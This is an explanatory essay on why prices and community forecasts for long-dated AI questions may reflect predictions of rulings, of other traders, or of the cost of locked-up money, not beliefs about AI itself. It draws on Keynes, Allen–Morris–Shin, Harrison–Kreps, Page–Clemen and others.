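# Long-dated AI forecasting questions and the incentive to predict other forecasters

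## What does a long-dated AI question pay a forecaster for?

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events. Users of a forecasting site instead enter probabilities, which the site scores once the answer is known. Both host questions about artificial intelligence, including long-dated ones, whose answers are due a year or more ahead. A typical long-dated question is "Will an AI system do X by 2035?" People then cite the market price, or the combined forecast of the site's users, as an estimate of what AI will do.

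Whether the number can be read that way depends on what earns participants money or points. A person can profit from a 2035 question by knowing a lot about AI, but might also profit by knowing how a committee will interpret the question's wording or by guessing what other traders will think next spring. John Maynard Keynes described this guessing about other traders in the stock market of the 1930s, and a question with nine years left gives people plenty of time to do it.

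### Contracts, prices and rulings

The basic instrument is a contract that pays one dollar if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) call this a "winner-take-all" contract in *Prediction Markets*. On Polymarket, an exchange where users trade such contracts with one another, one dollar creates a Yes share and a No share, and the winning share redeems for the dollar. Someone who buys a Yes share for 40 cents stands to gain 60 cents or lose 40. They can also sell the share at any time before the market resolves.

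People read the price as a probability because traders can expect to profit by correcting it when it is wrong. A FAQ on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, explains how this works. Suppose a contract on an election result costs 30 cents and a reliable forecaster gives that result a 90 percent chance. A trader who trusts the forecaster expects to triple her money, so she buys, which pushes the price up. At 45 cents she still expects to double her money, and she has a reason to keep buying until the price reaches 90 cents. Traders who think the price is too high push it down by selling.

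Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe a contract that the exchange Tradesports listed in 2003 on whether Admiral John Poindexter, a Pentagon research official, would be out of his post by the end of August. Early trades implied a 40 percent chance. On July 31, press reports that he would soon resign pushed the price to around 80 within minutes. It slid back toward 50 in August while he remained in his post, then closed at 96 on the day he submitted his resignation letter.

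Reading a price as a probability depends on several assumptions. Wolfers and Zitzewitz assume risk neutrality, meaning that traders care only about their average winnings. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) adds other conditions, including competitive trading, no fees and enough money in the market. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, challenged the habit of calling prices "market probabilities" when traders hold different beliefs. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, answered that across a broad class of models the price is usually close to the traders' average belief. In the model of *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026), the average weights each trader's belief by the dollars they bet.

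Grant all of this, and the price is roughly an average belief. It remains to ask what the belief is about.

A contract pays according to its question's resolution, the ruling that fixes the answer. At Polymarket, anyone may propose an answer by posting a bond, typically $750, and the proposal stands if nobody disputes it within two hours. After two disputes, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on the answer. Polymarket advises traders to read the rules before buying, since the title only describes the question and the rules "define how it resolves". A wrong ruling costs a correct forecaster money. In an example from the Astral Codex Ten FAQ, a trader who spots a 10 percent mispricing but sees a 15 percent chance that the exchange will fail, steal the money or rule wrongly should expect to lose money by correcting it.

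### Scoring without trading

A forecasting site has no market price, so it needs a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the best-known one in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He complained that weather forecasters were tempted to play the scoring system, because working out how a forecast would score was often easier than working out the weather, and he wanted a score that gave them no reason to do so.

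The modern Brier score for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Lower scores are better. Brier's original version adds the squared differences for both answers, so it runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. A forecaster who says 0.40 scores 0.36 if the answer is Yes, since (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36, and 0.16 if it is No. A site averages these scores over many questions.

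Now suppose this forecaster really believes 0.40, sees everyone else at 0.60, and thinks about joining them. By her own lights the honest report has an expected score of 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24. Reporting 0.60 gives 0.4 × 0.16 + 0.6 × 0.36 = 0.28, which is worse. The result is general. If she believes *q* and reports *p*, her expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

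Her report doesn't affect the term *q*(1 − *q*). The other term is zero when she reports exactly what she believes and positive otherwise, so her expected penalty is smallest when her forecast matches her belief. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define a proper scoring rule as one with this property.

Many natural-looking scoring formulas are not proper. *Scores FAQ*, the scoring guide of the large forecasting site Metaculus, gives the example of a rule where the score is the probability placed on the correct answer. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, the honest forecast is about 17 percent and earns 0.72 on average. A forecast of 5 percent earns 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Metaculus bases its own scores on the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, which is proper.

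In this technical sense, an honest forecast is a sincere prediction of the resolver's ruling, because the *y* in the formula is whatever the resolver enters. This matters for vague questions, where a forecaster may think that AI will probably do X but that the resolver will probably rule that it didn't. She then gets her best expected score by forecasting that ruling.

### Keynes's newspaper competition

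Markets also let forecasters sell early, and the standard comparison for this comes from Keynes's *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). He likened professional investment to a type of newspaper competition of the time, in which readers chose the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs and the prize went to the entrant whose choice came closest to the average preferences of all the entrants. An entrant who wants to win ignores which faces she finds prettiest. She also has to look beyond the faces most people find prettiest, because the other entrants are making the same calculation. Keynes wrote that players end up "anticipating what average opinion expects the average opinion to be", and he believed that some carried this reasoning to the fourth, fifth and higher degrees. Economists call such games beauty contests, and they call beliefs about other people's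 beliefs higher-order beliefs.

Keynes thought investors had a sensible reason to predict the market's valuations. He argued that it makes no sense to pay 25 for an investment you think is worth 30 if you also think the market will value it at 20 three months from now.

In *Guessing Games*, the economist Rajiv Sethi connects the passage to prediction markets through an experiment by Rosemarie Nagel. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to half the group's average wins. If all the players reasoned fully and trusted each other to do the same, they would all choose zero. In practice, the winning number is often in the high teens, and a player who chooses zero because it is theoretically correct, without considering what the others will choose, loses.

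Prediction contracts have one advantage over shares. A share can trade indefinitely without anyone ruling on its true worth, but a contract eventually resolves and normally pays its holder a dollar or nothing. The prospect of that payout moves the price toward the eventual outcome, though it is much less clear how strong this effect is nine years before resolution.

### One contract, three buyers

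Take an invented contract, "AI does X by 2035", trading at 0.40 with nine years left.

An engineer buys the share and plans to hold it until the question resolves. She has studied the technology, puts the chance that AI does X by the deadline at 0.70, and expects the ruling to be correct. She therefore expects the share to pay 70 cents on average in 2035, a return of about 6.4 percent a year. She would revise her estimate in response to evidence about AI.

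A lawyer buys it too, though he thinks the engineer is far too optimistic. He gives AI a 0.30 chance of actually doing X, which alone would make the contract overpriced. But under the rules, credible press reports of success are enough for a Yes. He expects such reports in every future where AI succeeds and in half of those where it falls short, so he puts the chance of a Yes ruling at 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5, or 0.65. He would pay to learn how the resolver ruled on similar wording, which sources it trusts, and who votes.

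The third buyer is a day trader with no view about 2035. She has heard that a leading AI company will show a new model within three months, and she knows how traders react to demonstrations. She estimates a 70 percent chance that the price rises to 0.50 and a 30 percent chance that it falls to 0.35. Her expected price is therefore 0.455, a gain of nearly 14 percent in three months. She plans to sell then, so it matters to her only whether other traders think the demonstration is evidence about X.

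None of the three traders is making a mistake. Each bought the same share at the same price, and their orders look alike on the exchange. If the price rises from 0.40 to 0.45, an observer can't tell from the rise alone whether the traders behind it learned something about AI, the rulebook or one another.

A market participant may earn money by correctly predicting the event, the ruling, or a later price. On a forecasting site, the community prediction, which is the published aggregate of everyone's forecasts, takes the place of the price. Forecasters there have no shares to sell, but some arrangements reward them for being close to the community prediction or for predicting where it will move.

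### What pulls the three apart

On a short, clear question, the three buyers would do nearly the same work. Suppose the contract is on whether this month's official inflation figure, due on Thursday, exceeds 3 percent. The lawyer has nothing to interpret, because the published figure is the criterion. The day trader can still sell on Wednesday, but her buyer collects on Thursday and will pay only what the figure seems likely to justify. She therefore has to forecast the figure to forecast Wednesday's price, more or less as the engineer does.

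When the payout is nine years off, the day trader's buyer may also plan to resell, and so may the next buyer, so the person who finally collects on the ruling can be many sales away. Whether the price then drifts from the traders' beliefs about the event depends on what each trader expects of the others. Money tied up in the question also can't earn returns elsewhere, which discourages the people best placed to keep the price accurate. The Astral Codex Ten FAQ notes that if stocks return 5 percent a year, nobody gains by correcting a 4 percent error on a question that takes a year to settle, and the problem is worse for a question such as whether there will be artificial general intelligence in 2050.

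The rules for resolving a question are also more likely to fail over a long period. In 1994 the Iowa Electronic Markets offered contracts that paid according to the number of Senate seats each party won. Wolfers and Zitzewitz recount that the day after the election, with some votes still uncounted, Senator Richard Shelby of Alabama switched from the Democrats to the Republicans. In a company's internal market on whether a software project would meet its deadline, the client moved the deadline. Both questions had looked well specified, and neither ran for as long as a decade. A question about AI in 2035 may depend on a test that nobody runs by then, or on a word whose meaning has changed.

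Tighter wording can make a question far easier to resolve, but it can also change what forecasters are predicting. Wolfers and Zitzewitz observe that exchanges listed contracts on whether anyone would have found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq by a given date, rather than on whether Iraq had them. A trader who was sure that the weapons existed but doubted that inspectors would find them had good reason to bet on No.

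*Evidence Markets* (2026), a proposal for markets that traders settle by submitting evidence, makes the same distinction between belief about an event and belief about its resolution. It claims that the two are the same in traditional markets because traders cannot affect the ruling. That seems too generous, since a trader who cannot affect the ruling can still expect the resolver to make a mistake, or expect the rules to cover something other than the event in the question's title.

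A near deadline doesn't fully remove the incentive to predict other traders. Sethi describes an account that appeared on Polymarket on January 14, 2026, and spent more than $40,000, at an average of 15.6 cents a share, betting that the United States would strike Iran that day. While it was buying, the price rose as high as 55 cents. No strike came, and the shares expired worthless. Sethi thinks it quite likely that the trader knew of a real plan that was called off at the last minute. But he also suggests that the purchases may have been meant to attract traders who copy suspected insiders, so that a second account could sell to them at the higher price. That scheme would require no information about Iran and could be completed in an afternoon.

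On long and short questions alike, forecasters therefore differ in how far they predict the ruling or a later price instead of the event. Keynes similarly granted that the stock market has some serious long-term investors, and thought it made a vast difference whether they or the game-players had more influence. It is hard to find out which group dominates a given market. In 2003 Wolfers and Zitzewitz suspected a bubble in the Tradesports contract on Hillary Clinton winning the Democratic nomination, because she had publicly said she was not a candidate and the traders' own discussions suggested they were betting on price movements. They conceded that the buyers might instead have had access to campaign insiders who knew more about her intentions. Telling these explanations apart requires evidence of what the traders believed and when they meant to sell, which a price series does not contain.

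## Why does planning to sell early turn forecasting into guessing other traders' beliefs?

The day trader who bought the 2035 contract at 40 cents plans to sell it in three months, so she has to forecast its price then. According to an old argument, this makes no difference. Her buyer will pay what the contract seems likely to sell for later, the next buyer will reason the same way, and the last buyer will be paid according to the ruling. If everyone works backwards from that ruling, every price should reflect the chance of a Yes. In *Herd on the Street*, Froot, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) call this the classical response to worries about short-term trading, but say it fits badly with how professional traders describe their own work.

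The argument is sound when all traders have the same information and interpret it the same way. It can fail when each trader knows something the others don't. *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets* (Allen, Morris and Shin, 2006) works out the reason in detail.

### Working back from the last trading date

In their model, an asset makes a single payment after the last trading date. The amount is fixed at the start, but nobody knows it. Each trader buys on one date and must sell on the next, when a new group of traders arrives. Everyone sees the same public estimate of the payment, and each trader also has a private estimate, which has its own error but is right on average.

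Traders who buy on the last date will hold the asset until it pays. Leaving aside an adjustment for risk, the price on that date is therefore their average expectation of the payment. Traders who buy one date earlier will sell at the last date's price, so they pay their average guess of that price, which is a guess about the next group's average guess. Each step further back adds a layer:

price today = average guess today of the average guess tomorrow of … the average guess on the last date of the payment.

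If there were only one forecaster, predicting their later forecast would give the same probability as forecasting the event itself. Someone who expects to put a probability at 0.60 tomorrow, on average, should already put it at 0.60 today. Statisticians call this the law of iterated expectations. The law generally fails for the average expectation of people with different information, and Allen and colleagues base their argument on this failure.

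### An example with an arrival year

Suppose a contract pays more the later AI first does X, so that traders can quote its price as a year. A widely read report gives the year as 2032, but the true answer is 2028. Each trader also has a private estimate based on her own evidence, and these estimates scatter around 2028. Each private estimate is exactly as reliable as the report.

Suppose a trader's own evidence points to 2028. She gives the two sources equal weight, so she believes the answer is 2030. The average belief across all traders is also 2030, because the errors in their private evidence cancel out.

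Now she has to guess that average belief. She knows everyone else has read the report. She hasn't seen their private evidence, but she expects it to centre on the true year, and her best estimate of that is 2030. She therefore expects the others to average 2032 with 2030 and arrive at 2031. If she has to guess what the others will guess about the average belief, the same reasoning gives 2031.5.

In general, let *y* be the public estimate, θ the truth, *a* the precision of the public estimate and *b* the precision of each private one. Precision means one divided by the variance, so a more reliable estimate has a higher precision. After *k* rounds of averaging, the result is

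[1 − (*b*/(*a* + *b*))ᵏ] *y* + (*b*/(*a* + *b*))ᵏ θ.

Each round multiplies the weight on the truth by *b*/(*a* + *b*), and the public estimate picks up whatever the truth loses. More precise private evidence slows this down without stopping it:

| Rounds | Private evidence as precise as the report | Private evidence three times as precise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2030 | 2029 |
| 2 | 2031 | 2029.75 |
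| 3 | 2031.5 | 2030.31 |
| 4 | 2031.75 | 2030.73 |
| 9 | 2031.99 | 2031.70 |

If every buyer plans to sell at the next trading date, the number of rounds equals the number of trading dates left, including today's. If buyers plan to hold until the payment, there is only one round. A longer wait matters only because it gives a contract more chances to change hands.

Traders who plan to sell early give extra weight to the public estimate because it is a better guide to other traders' opinions than to the truth. Private errors cancel out in the average opinion, but an error in the public estimate shifts everyone's opinion in the same direction. The estimate therefore helps a trader predict the others even if she suspects it is wrong.

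The exact formula assumes normal distributions, but the payoff of a contract that pays a dollar or nothing isn't normally distributed. Allen and colleagues note that with other distributions, a single round can move the average away from the public estimate. After many rounds, though, the average ends up at what someone with only the public information would expect, as long as all the traders started with the same prior (their beliefs before seeing any evidence).

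### What traders learn from the price

So far the example has ignored what traders can learn from the price about each other's information. In the full model they do learn from it, but imperfectly, because random changes in the amount of the asset for sale also affect the price. Economists usually attribute these changes to "noise traders", who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value.

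With this learning included, the price on average falls between the formula's result and the traders' average belief. It is still further from the truth than their average belief on every date except the last. The weight on the original public estimate shrinks as the payment approaches, so the price moves toward the truth in small steps, which looks like a trend to an observer.

The figure of 2031.75 is therefore an extreme, which the model approaches as traders become very averse to risk and trade so little on their own evidence that the price reveals almost none of it. If traders don't mind risk at all, they trade so aggressively that the price reveals all of that evidence and the gap closes.

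*Higher Order Expectations in Asset Pricing* (Bacchetta and van Wincoop, 2008) gives a more intuitive account of who buys. Suppose the public news about an asset is too optimistic. Most traders' own evidence will then be less favorable than the news. Each concludes that her evidence is probably too pessimistic and that others have seen something better. She then expects the market to be too optimistic tomorrow, so she buys today to sell at the inflated price. She can do this without raising her own forecast of the asset's payoff.

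The resulting gap between price and expected payments, which they call the "higher order wedge", is zero if private evidence is either worthless or perfect, and largest somewhere in between. It also disappears if everything traders know privately today will be public by the next trading date. A trader who learns Thursday's inflation figure early loses that advantage on Thursday, but an engineer's private view of AI in 2035 will stay private for years.

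In a numerical example by Bacchetta and van Wincoop, where traders receive evidence up to 50 periods ahead, the wedge cuts the correlation between an asset's price and the value of its future payments from 0.82 to 0.29. They chose the inputs to show that the effect can be large and did not fit them to market data. The asset in their example also pays dividends forever, so these figures don't estimate the effect for a contract with a deadline.

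### What is worth finding out

These models take traders' evidence as given. Froot and colleagues let traders choose what to study. In their model, an asset's value is the sum of two unknown quantities, and each speculator has time to learn only one. The exchange executes half of the speculators' orders on a first date and half on a second, and no speculator knows in advance which date she will get. Everyone sells on a third date. With some probability, the asset's true value becomes public in time for that sale, and this probability measures how long the speculators' horizon is.

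If the value is certain to become public before speculators sell, they want to know what others have missed. When too many of them study the first quantity, their trades make the price reflect it, and the second becomes more profitable to learn. They end up dividing their efforts in the way that makes prices most informative.

The incentive reverses if the value doesn't become public before the speculators sell. A speculator who alone studies the second quantity can then be right and earn nothing, because she needs others to trade on the same information after she does but before she sells. The only stable outcomes are those where all the speculators study the same quantity, which can be either one. An even split is possible in principle, but as soon as one person switches, the others want to follow.

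For the cases in between, Froot and colleagues computed examples with 20 speculators. With a 25 percent chance that the value becomes public in time, the speculators still divide evenly between the two quantities. At 5 percent, they cluster on one or the other.

They then replaced one of the quantities with a number unrelated to the asset's value. At a 1.5 percent chance of timely news, no speculator chooses to study the irrelevant number. At 0.5 percent, there are two possible outcomes, and the model doesn't determine which will occur. In one, most speculators study the irrelevant number and make money, since each expects the others' trades to move the price. In the other, they all study the real value. If the chance falls to exactly zero, studying the irrelevant number no longer makes money, because the professional dealers who set the price have no reason to react to orders unless at least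 a few people are trading on the real value.

The day trader is close to the short end of this scale. Unless AI does X very soon, the chance of a ruling within her three months is tiny. If other traders follow a famous benchmark, she does best to follow it too, even when some neglected measure would be more informative about X. But in the basic model, this result no longer holds if a new group of informed traders arrives on the third date and all of them hold the asset until it pays. The authors suggest that bunching could survive if each new group also sold early, and they sketch such a model without solving it.

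### Paying for the right to resell

A price can also rise above what anybody thinks the asset is worth even when no one has private information. In *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations*, Harrison and Kreps (1978) assume that all investors see the same facts but disagree about what they imply. By their definition, investors are speculating when they would offer less for an asset that they could never sell.

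Their example is a stock that pays either one dollar or nothing each period. After a period without a dividend, the first group of investors puts the chance of a dividend next period at 1/2, and the second group puts it at 1/3. After a period with a dividend, the first group puts the chance at 1/3 and the second at 3/4. Both groups value a dollar next period at 75 cents today. If they had to hold the stock forever, the first group would pay $1.33 after a period without a dividend and $1.22 after a period with one. The second group would pay $1.45 and $1.91.

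The second group values the stock more highly than the first does, at 1.45 after a period without a dividend and 1.91 after a dividend. But after a period without a dividend, the first group thinks a dividend is more likely to come soon than the second group does, and it knows that the second group will value the stock at 1.91 once one arrives. Buying the stock to sell at that moment is worth 1.75 to the first group. This in turn makes the stock worth more to the second group, which can sell it back when the dividends stop. The price settles at 24/13, or about 1.85, after a period without a dividend and at 27/13, or about 2.08, after a dividend. Both prices are higher than the value either group places on holding the stock forever.

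The same thing can happen to a contract with a deadline. In this invented case, two groups of traders both give "AI does X by 2035" a 40 percent chance, and a public demonstration is due next year. The first group is 90 percent sure that the demonstration will succeed but thinks it has no bearing on X. The second group gives it a 50 percent chance, and would move to 0.70 after a success and 0.10 after a failure. If nobody can bet against the contract, the first group will pay

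0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.67,

because it expects to sell to the second group after a success and can always keep a contract it values at 0.40. The price is 67 cents, although every trader in the market thinks the probability is 40 percent.

The argument is weakest in assuming that traders can't bet against the contract. Harrison and Kreps forbid short sales, which are bets that a price will fall, and regard this as their key assumption. But on Polymarket a pessimist can buy No. With Yes at 67 cents, No should cost 33, and every trader in the example thinks No is worth 60. The right to resell also can't inflate both prices at once. The same calculation for No gives a price of 75 cents, but anyone could create a share of each for a dollar and sell the pair for $1.42.

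Harrison and Kreps believed the effect would survive in a weaker form if investors could sell short, but Bacchetta and van Wincoop read the later literature as showing that it disappears. For prediction contracts, a lot depends on whether the people who think No is underpriced have the money to buy it and are willing to leave that money invested.

### The case for patient traders

In *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations*, Tirole (1982) makes the general case against all such effects. He imagines a speaker who opens a seminar by stating a proposition and offering to bet on it. Only people with a counterexample in mind will accept. The speaker can work this out, so he withdraws the offer. Among rational people who start from the same prior, an offer to trade is evidence that the other side knows something, and nobody can expect to profit from superior information.

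Speculation can occur only if at least one of Tirole's assumptions fails. Some traders might enjoy risk, start from different priors, trade without regard to the price, or want insurance against some other loss. Harrison and Kreps assume different priors, while Allen and colleagues and Froot and colleagues assume that some people trade regardless of the price. A public market on AI plausibly attracts both kinds of trader.

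Tirole also finds that in a market with a fixed final date, the price equals what each active trader would pay to hold the asset to the end, even if traders plan only one period ahead. His result differs from Allen and colleagues' because his traders don't mind risk and nobody in his market trades at random. Short horizons alone are therefore not enough to make the price differ from traders' beliefs about the event. The market must also have noise, so that traders can't read the truth from the price, and something that stops informed people from betting as heavily as they otherwise would.

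A patient trader can ignore the later prices. In the arrival-year example, suppose the price is 2031.75 and a trader who expects 2030 is willing to wait for the payment. She can bet on an earlier date and expect to gain the difference of 1.75 years, but she will limit her bet. In the model of Allen and colleagues, a trader's position is her risk tolerance times the gap between her expectation and the price, divided by the variance of what she will receive. When the outcome is very uncertain, she bets little, so closing the gap takes many such traders or a few with high risk tolerance.

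Allen and colleagues analyzed a market with two trading dates in which every trader holds to the end. When random trading is heavy, the average price is the same on both dates and equals the traders' average belief. In the example, that gives 2030 instead of 2031. Patient traders don't need to guess what others believe, but their average is still later than 2028 because the report has misled them too.

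Real markets presumably contain both kinds of trader. Allen and colleagues suggest modelling traders who might need their money early, and say the price would move smoothly between the two results as the chance of this rises. They also cite simulations by Bacchetta and van Wincoop in which long-lived and short-lived traders produced fairly similar prices. We therefore shouldn't assume that a few patient traders would restore an accurate price, or that a few impatient ones would ruin it.

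Traders can have sensible reasons to be impatient. Froot and colleagues mention fund managers who have to prove their skill to clients soon, and investors who would miss later opportunities if their money were tied up. Both reasons are stronger when the wait is nine years.

### When short-term trading does little harm

Cespa and Vives (2015), in *The Beauty Contest and Short-Term Trading*, raise a different objection. They write that the beauty contest "tells just part of the story", and show that even with short-term traders, the price can be closer to the truth than the traders' average belief.

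The difference is that Allen and colleagues model random demand as independent from one date to the next, while Cespa and Vives let it persist, as it would if a group of enthusiasts kept buying Yes month after month. Cespa and Vives cite evidence of such persistence in the stock market, including an estimate that over 95 percent of uninformed traders' positions remain after a year.

When noise persists, early traders' behavior can reinforce itself in two ways, which Cespa and Vives call the high-information and low-information equilibria. In the high-information equilibrium, early traders bet heavily on their private evidence, so the first price contains most of what they know. Later traders who see strong demand can then infer that it probably comes from the enthusiasts, and they don't let it move the price much. This makes the resale price more predictable, which makes it safe for the early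 traders to bet heavily. In the low-information equilibrium, early traders hold back, so later demand is harder to interpret and resale prices vary more, which makes holding back prudent. This second equilibrium has the same properties as the result of Allen and colleagues, and it is the only one that remains when noise does not persist.

It is unclear which outcome an AI contract would resemble. In the paper's simulations, the low-information equilibrium is always stable, meaning the market returns to it after a small disturbance. The high-information equilibrium becomes unstable if private evidence is far more precise than public information, and it disappears if public information is very precise.

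It also disappears if too much of the outcome is unknowable. In Cespa and Vives's baseline simulation, this happens once the variance of the unknowable part exceeds one fortieth of the variance of the part traders can learn about. They defend this limit as realistic for stocks, but a contract on AI in 2035 very likely exceeds it, because the answer depends on research nobody has done and a ruling nobody has made. This kind of uncertainty also weakens the case for patient traders. Long-term investors in the model would otherwise take a position on their private evidence and keep it until the end, but this uncertainty leads them to start using that evidence to bet on the next price too.

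## How much does locking up money distort a long-dated price?

A trader whose money is tied up in a contract gives up the return she could have earned elsewhere, which economists call her opportunity cost. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) gives the example of a trader who sees a contract at 50 cents and believes the true chance is 60 percent. If the question resolves in five years, she expects to gain 20 percent, but a bond paying 4 percent a year would earn slightly more at much lower risk.

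The engineer who bought the 2035 contract at 40 cents expects to earn 6.4 percent a year, more than the bond's 4 percent. A colleague who puts the chance at 0.50 also thinks the contract is too cheap, but she would expect only 2.5 percent a year and would do better with the bond. A buyer at 40 cents has to put the chance above 0.57 to expect more than 4 percent a year over nine years.

### The cheap side and the expensive side

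Someone who thinks 40 cents is too high must disagree with the price by more before she trades. She would buy No for 60 cents, which would grow to 85 cents in nine years at 4 percent a year, so she buys only if she gives Yes a chance below 0.15. Anyone who puts the chance of Yes between 0.15 and 0.57 doesn't trade.

In *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, Page and Clemen (2013) model a trader whose money would otherwise grow by a factor *b* before the question resolves. At price *p*, she buys Yes only if she thinks its probability is above *pb*, and buys No only if she thinks the probability of Yes is below 1 − (1 − *p*)*b*. They call the range between these two thresholds the no-trade region. A longer wait raises *b* and widens the region.

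In the example, the region reaches 25 points below the price but only 17 points above it, because No ties up more money than Yes. Antweiler (2012), in *Long-Term Prediction Markets*, calls this a "money-at-risk asymmetry" and shows that it biases the price. Maresca illustrates it with a two-cent error. If Yes costs 18 cents and is worth 20, a buyer expects to gain 11.1 percent. If Yes costs 20 cents and is worth 18, a trader correcting the price has to buy No for 80 cents when it is worth 82, for an expected gain of 2.5 percent. When the wait is long, the first return may still be worth having, but the second isn't. Prices therefore tend to stay too close to 50 cents. Low prices tend to stay too high, and high prices tend to stay too low because Yes is then the more expensive side.

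Page and Clemen reach the same result by asking which traders drop out. Even with no wait, the price in their model is somewhat closer to 50 cents than the median belief is, because each trader stakes a fixed budget, which buys more shares of the cheaper side. If beliefs cluster around a single peak, that peak is therefore farther from 50 cents than the price is. At a price of 80 cents, for example, many traders think the probability is slightly above 80 percent. Those traders stop buying when they have to wait for the payout, and the price falls. Page and Clemen checked this with simulated markets of 10,000 traders, using waits long enough for money invested elsewhere to grow by 10 or 20 percent. The distortion was strongest near zero and one.

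### Half a million trades on Intrade

To see whether real prices behave this way, Page and Clemen collected 512,612 transactions from 1,787 markets on Intrade, an exchange for bets on sports, politics and other events. The markets opened between August 2002 and February 2007 and lasted 205 days on average. For each price, they estimated how often the event happened. Since only one candidate can win an election, they grouped markets with linked outcomes, which gave 597 groups. They drew ten transactions from each group so that a presidential race with tens of thousands of trades wouldn't dominate the result.

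Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3 percent of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4 percent of the time. Page and Clemen then separated trades made more than 100 days before the market expired from later ones, and found a stronger bias toward 50 cents in the earlier trades, in both political and non-political markets. Maresca puts this bias at 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points for the earlier trades, measured at prices of 20 and 80 cents.

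This agrees with the theory, but locked money may not explain all of it. Across all horizons, political events priced at 20 cents happened only 10.9 percent of the time, a much larger gap than in other markets. Page and Clemen could only guess at the reason, suggesting that more people try to manipulate political prices. They also acknowledge that traders may have less information about distant events, which could hurt calibration even if waiting cost nothing.

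The prices closest to zero and one fit the theory worst. The model predicts the largest distortion there, but those prices were fairly well calibrated on Intrade. If savings accounts pay 5 percent, nobody interested only in profit should pay more than about 95 cents for a contract with a year to run, but Intrade's traders did. Page and Clemen suggest that the people still trading at such prices may enjoy gambling, or may want to influence what others infer from the price.

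They conclude that a market on an event a year or more away will produce either no price or a biased one. This is a strong claim, given that the longest market they studied ran 649 days. When Maresca extended their fitted curve to two years, it implied errors of more than 30 percentage points for events with a true chance of 5 or 95 percent, which he considers implausible. Over longer waits, the bias probably grows more slowly than it did on Intrade.

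Page and Clemen also asked whether anyone could have made money from the bias. They used the older half of the markets to work out a simple rule, buying above 50 cents and selling below, which returned an average of 9.55 percent when applied to the newer half. For a trader who discounts future money at 25 percent a year, the gain disappears.

Skilled traders may have good reason to discount at a rate as high as 25 percent. Someone who makes 2 percent on each of five short trades in a row earns more than 10 percent in total, which she can't do if her money is locked in a long contract. The people best able to correct a price on AI in 2035 may therefore be the ones with the most profitable other uses for their money.

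### A certain No at 82 cents

If a contract resolves in five years and every trader is sure the event won't happen, they all expect a No share to pay a dollar at the end. At 4 percent annual interest, that dollar is worth about 82 cents today. A trader who bought No at 95 cents would earn only about 1 percent a year, so she would rather keep her money in the bank. If nobody pays more than 82 cents for No, Yes can trade at 18 cents, and a newspaper could report an 18 percent chance even though every trader is sure the event won't happen.

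Eighteen cents is an upper limit, and the price reaches it only if somebody wants to hold Yes, such as a gambler or a day trader who hopes to sell at 25 cents after an exciting demonstration. Without such buyers, the price of Yes would be close to zero, however long the wait until the question resolves.

A discount for waiting can't apply to both sides of a contract, because the prices of Yes and No must add up to a dollar, apart from fees. Take an event that all traders give a 40 percent chance, again five years away. Multiplying each side's probability by the discount would put Yes at 33 cents and No at 49, for a total of 82 cents. On Polymarket, anyone could buy the pair at those prices and exchange it for a dollar immediately. If the wait makes one side cheap relative to its probability, the other side must be expensive.

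Locking up money thus gives a range of prices that nobody will correct by buying and holding. Let *D* be today's value of a dollar paid at resolution, and suppose everyone believes the probability is *q*. Holding Yes is worthwhile only if it costs less than *qD*, and holding No is worthwhile only if Yes costs more than 1 − (1 − *q*)*D*. Between those two prices, traders who plan to wait do nothing. The width of the range is 1 − *D*, whatever the belief. At 4 percent a year, the ranges for the Yes price are:

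| Years to resolution | Everyone believes 0% | Everyone believes 40% | Everyone believes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–4 cents | 38–42 cents | 87–90 cents |
| 2 | 0–8 cents | 37–45 cents | 83–91 cents |
| 5 | 0–18 cents | 33–51 cents | 74–92 cents |
| 9 | 0–30 cents | 28–58 cents | 63–93 cents |

For events that almost nobody expects, the price can only be wrong by being too high, and for near-certain events it is mostly too low. In the middle, it could be wrong in either direction. On the 2035 contract, patient traders who all put the probability at 40 percent would not trade at any price from 28 to 58 cents. The day trader can still make money inside that range, but only by predicting what others will pay next. Early selling creates this incentive to predict other traders, and locking up money protects it by keeping patient traders from correcting the price. However, real traders disagree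 with one another, and some have no better investment for their money, so actual prices should stray less than the table allows.

### Reading the discount from near-certain contracts

Nobody can observe the true probability of a typical event, which makes it hard to tell how much of a low price comes from waiting and how much from doubt. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, get around this by looking at contracts on outcomes that hardly anyone doubts. They write

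price = probability × *D*,

where *D* depends on the time left until the winning shares become redeemable. If the probability is practically one, the price is simply *D*. The No side of a Polymarket contract on Christ's return in 2025, for instance, traded near 96 cents for months. As a general formula this would run into the problem that both sides can't be cheap, but Gebele and Matthes estimate it only from the expensive side, and they note that the matching long shot may be overpriced as a result.

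They started with every Polymarket market listed up to the end of 2025. They kept markets that were open for at least two weeks and in which one side stayed at 90 cents or more for seven days in a row, then dropped those that later reversed sharply. They set aside markets whose shares traders can convert into one another, since conversion changes the discount. At each horizon they then looked at the highest prices, because these should reflect the least doubt about the outcome. They also checked some of the contracts by hand, including one on whether the Earth is flat.

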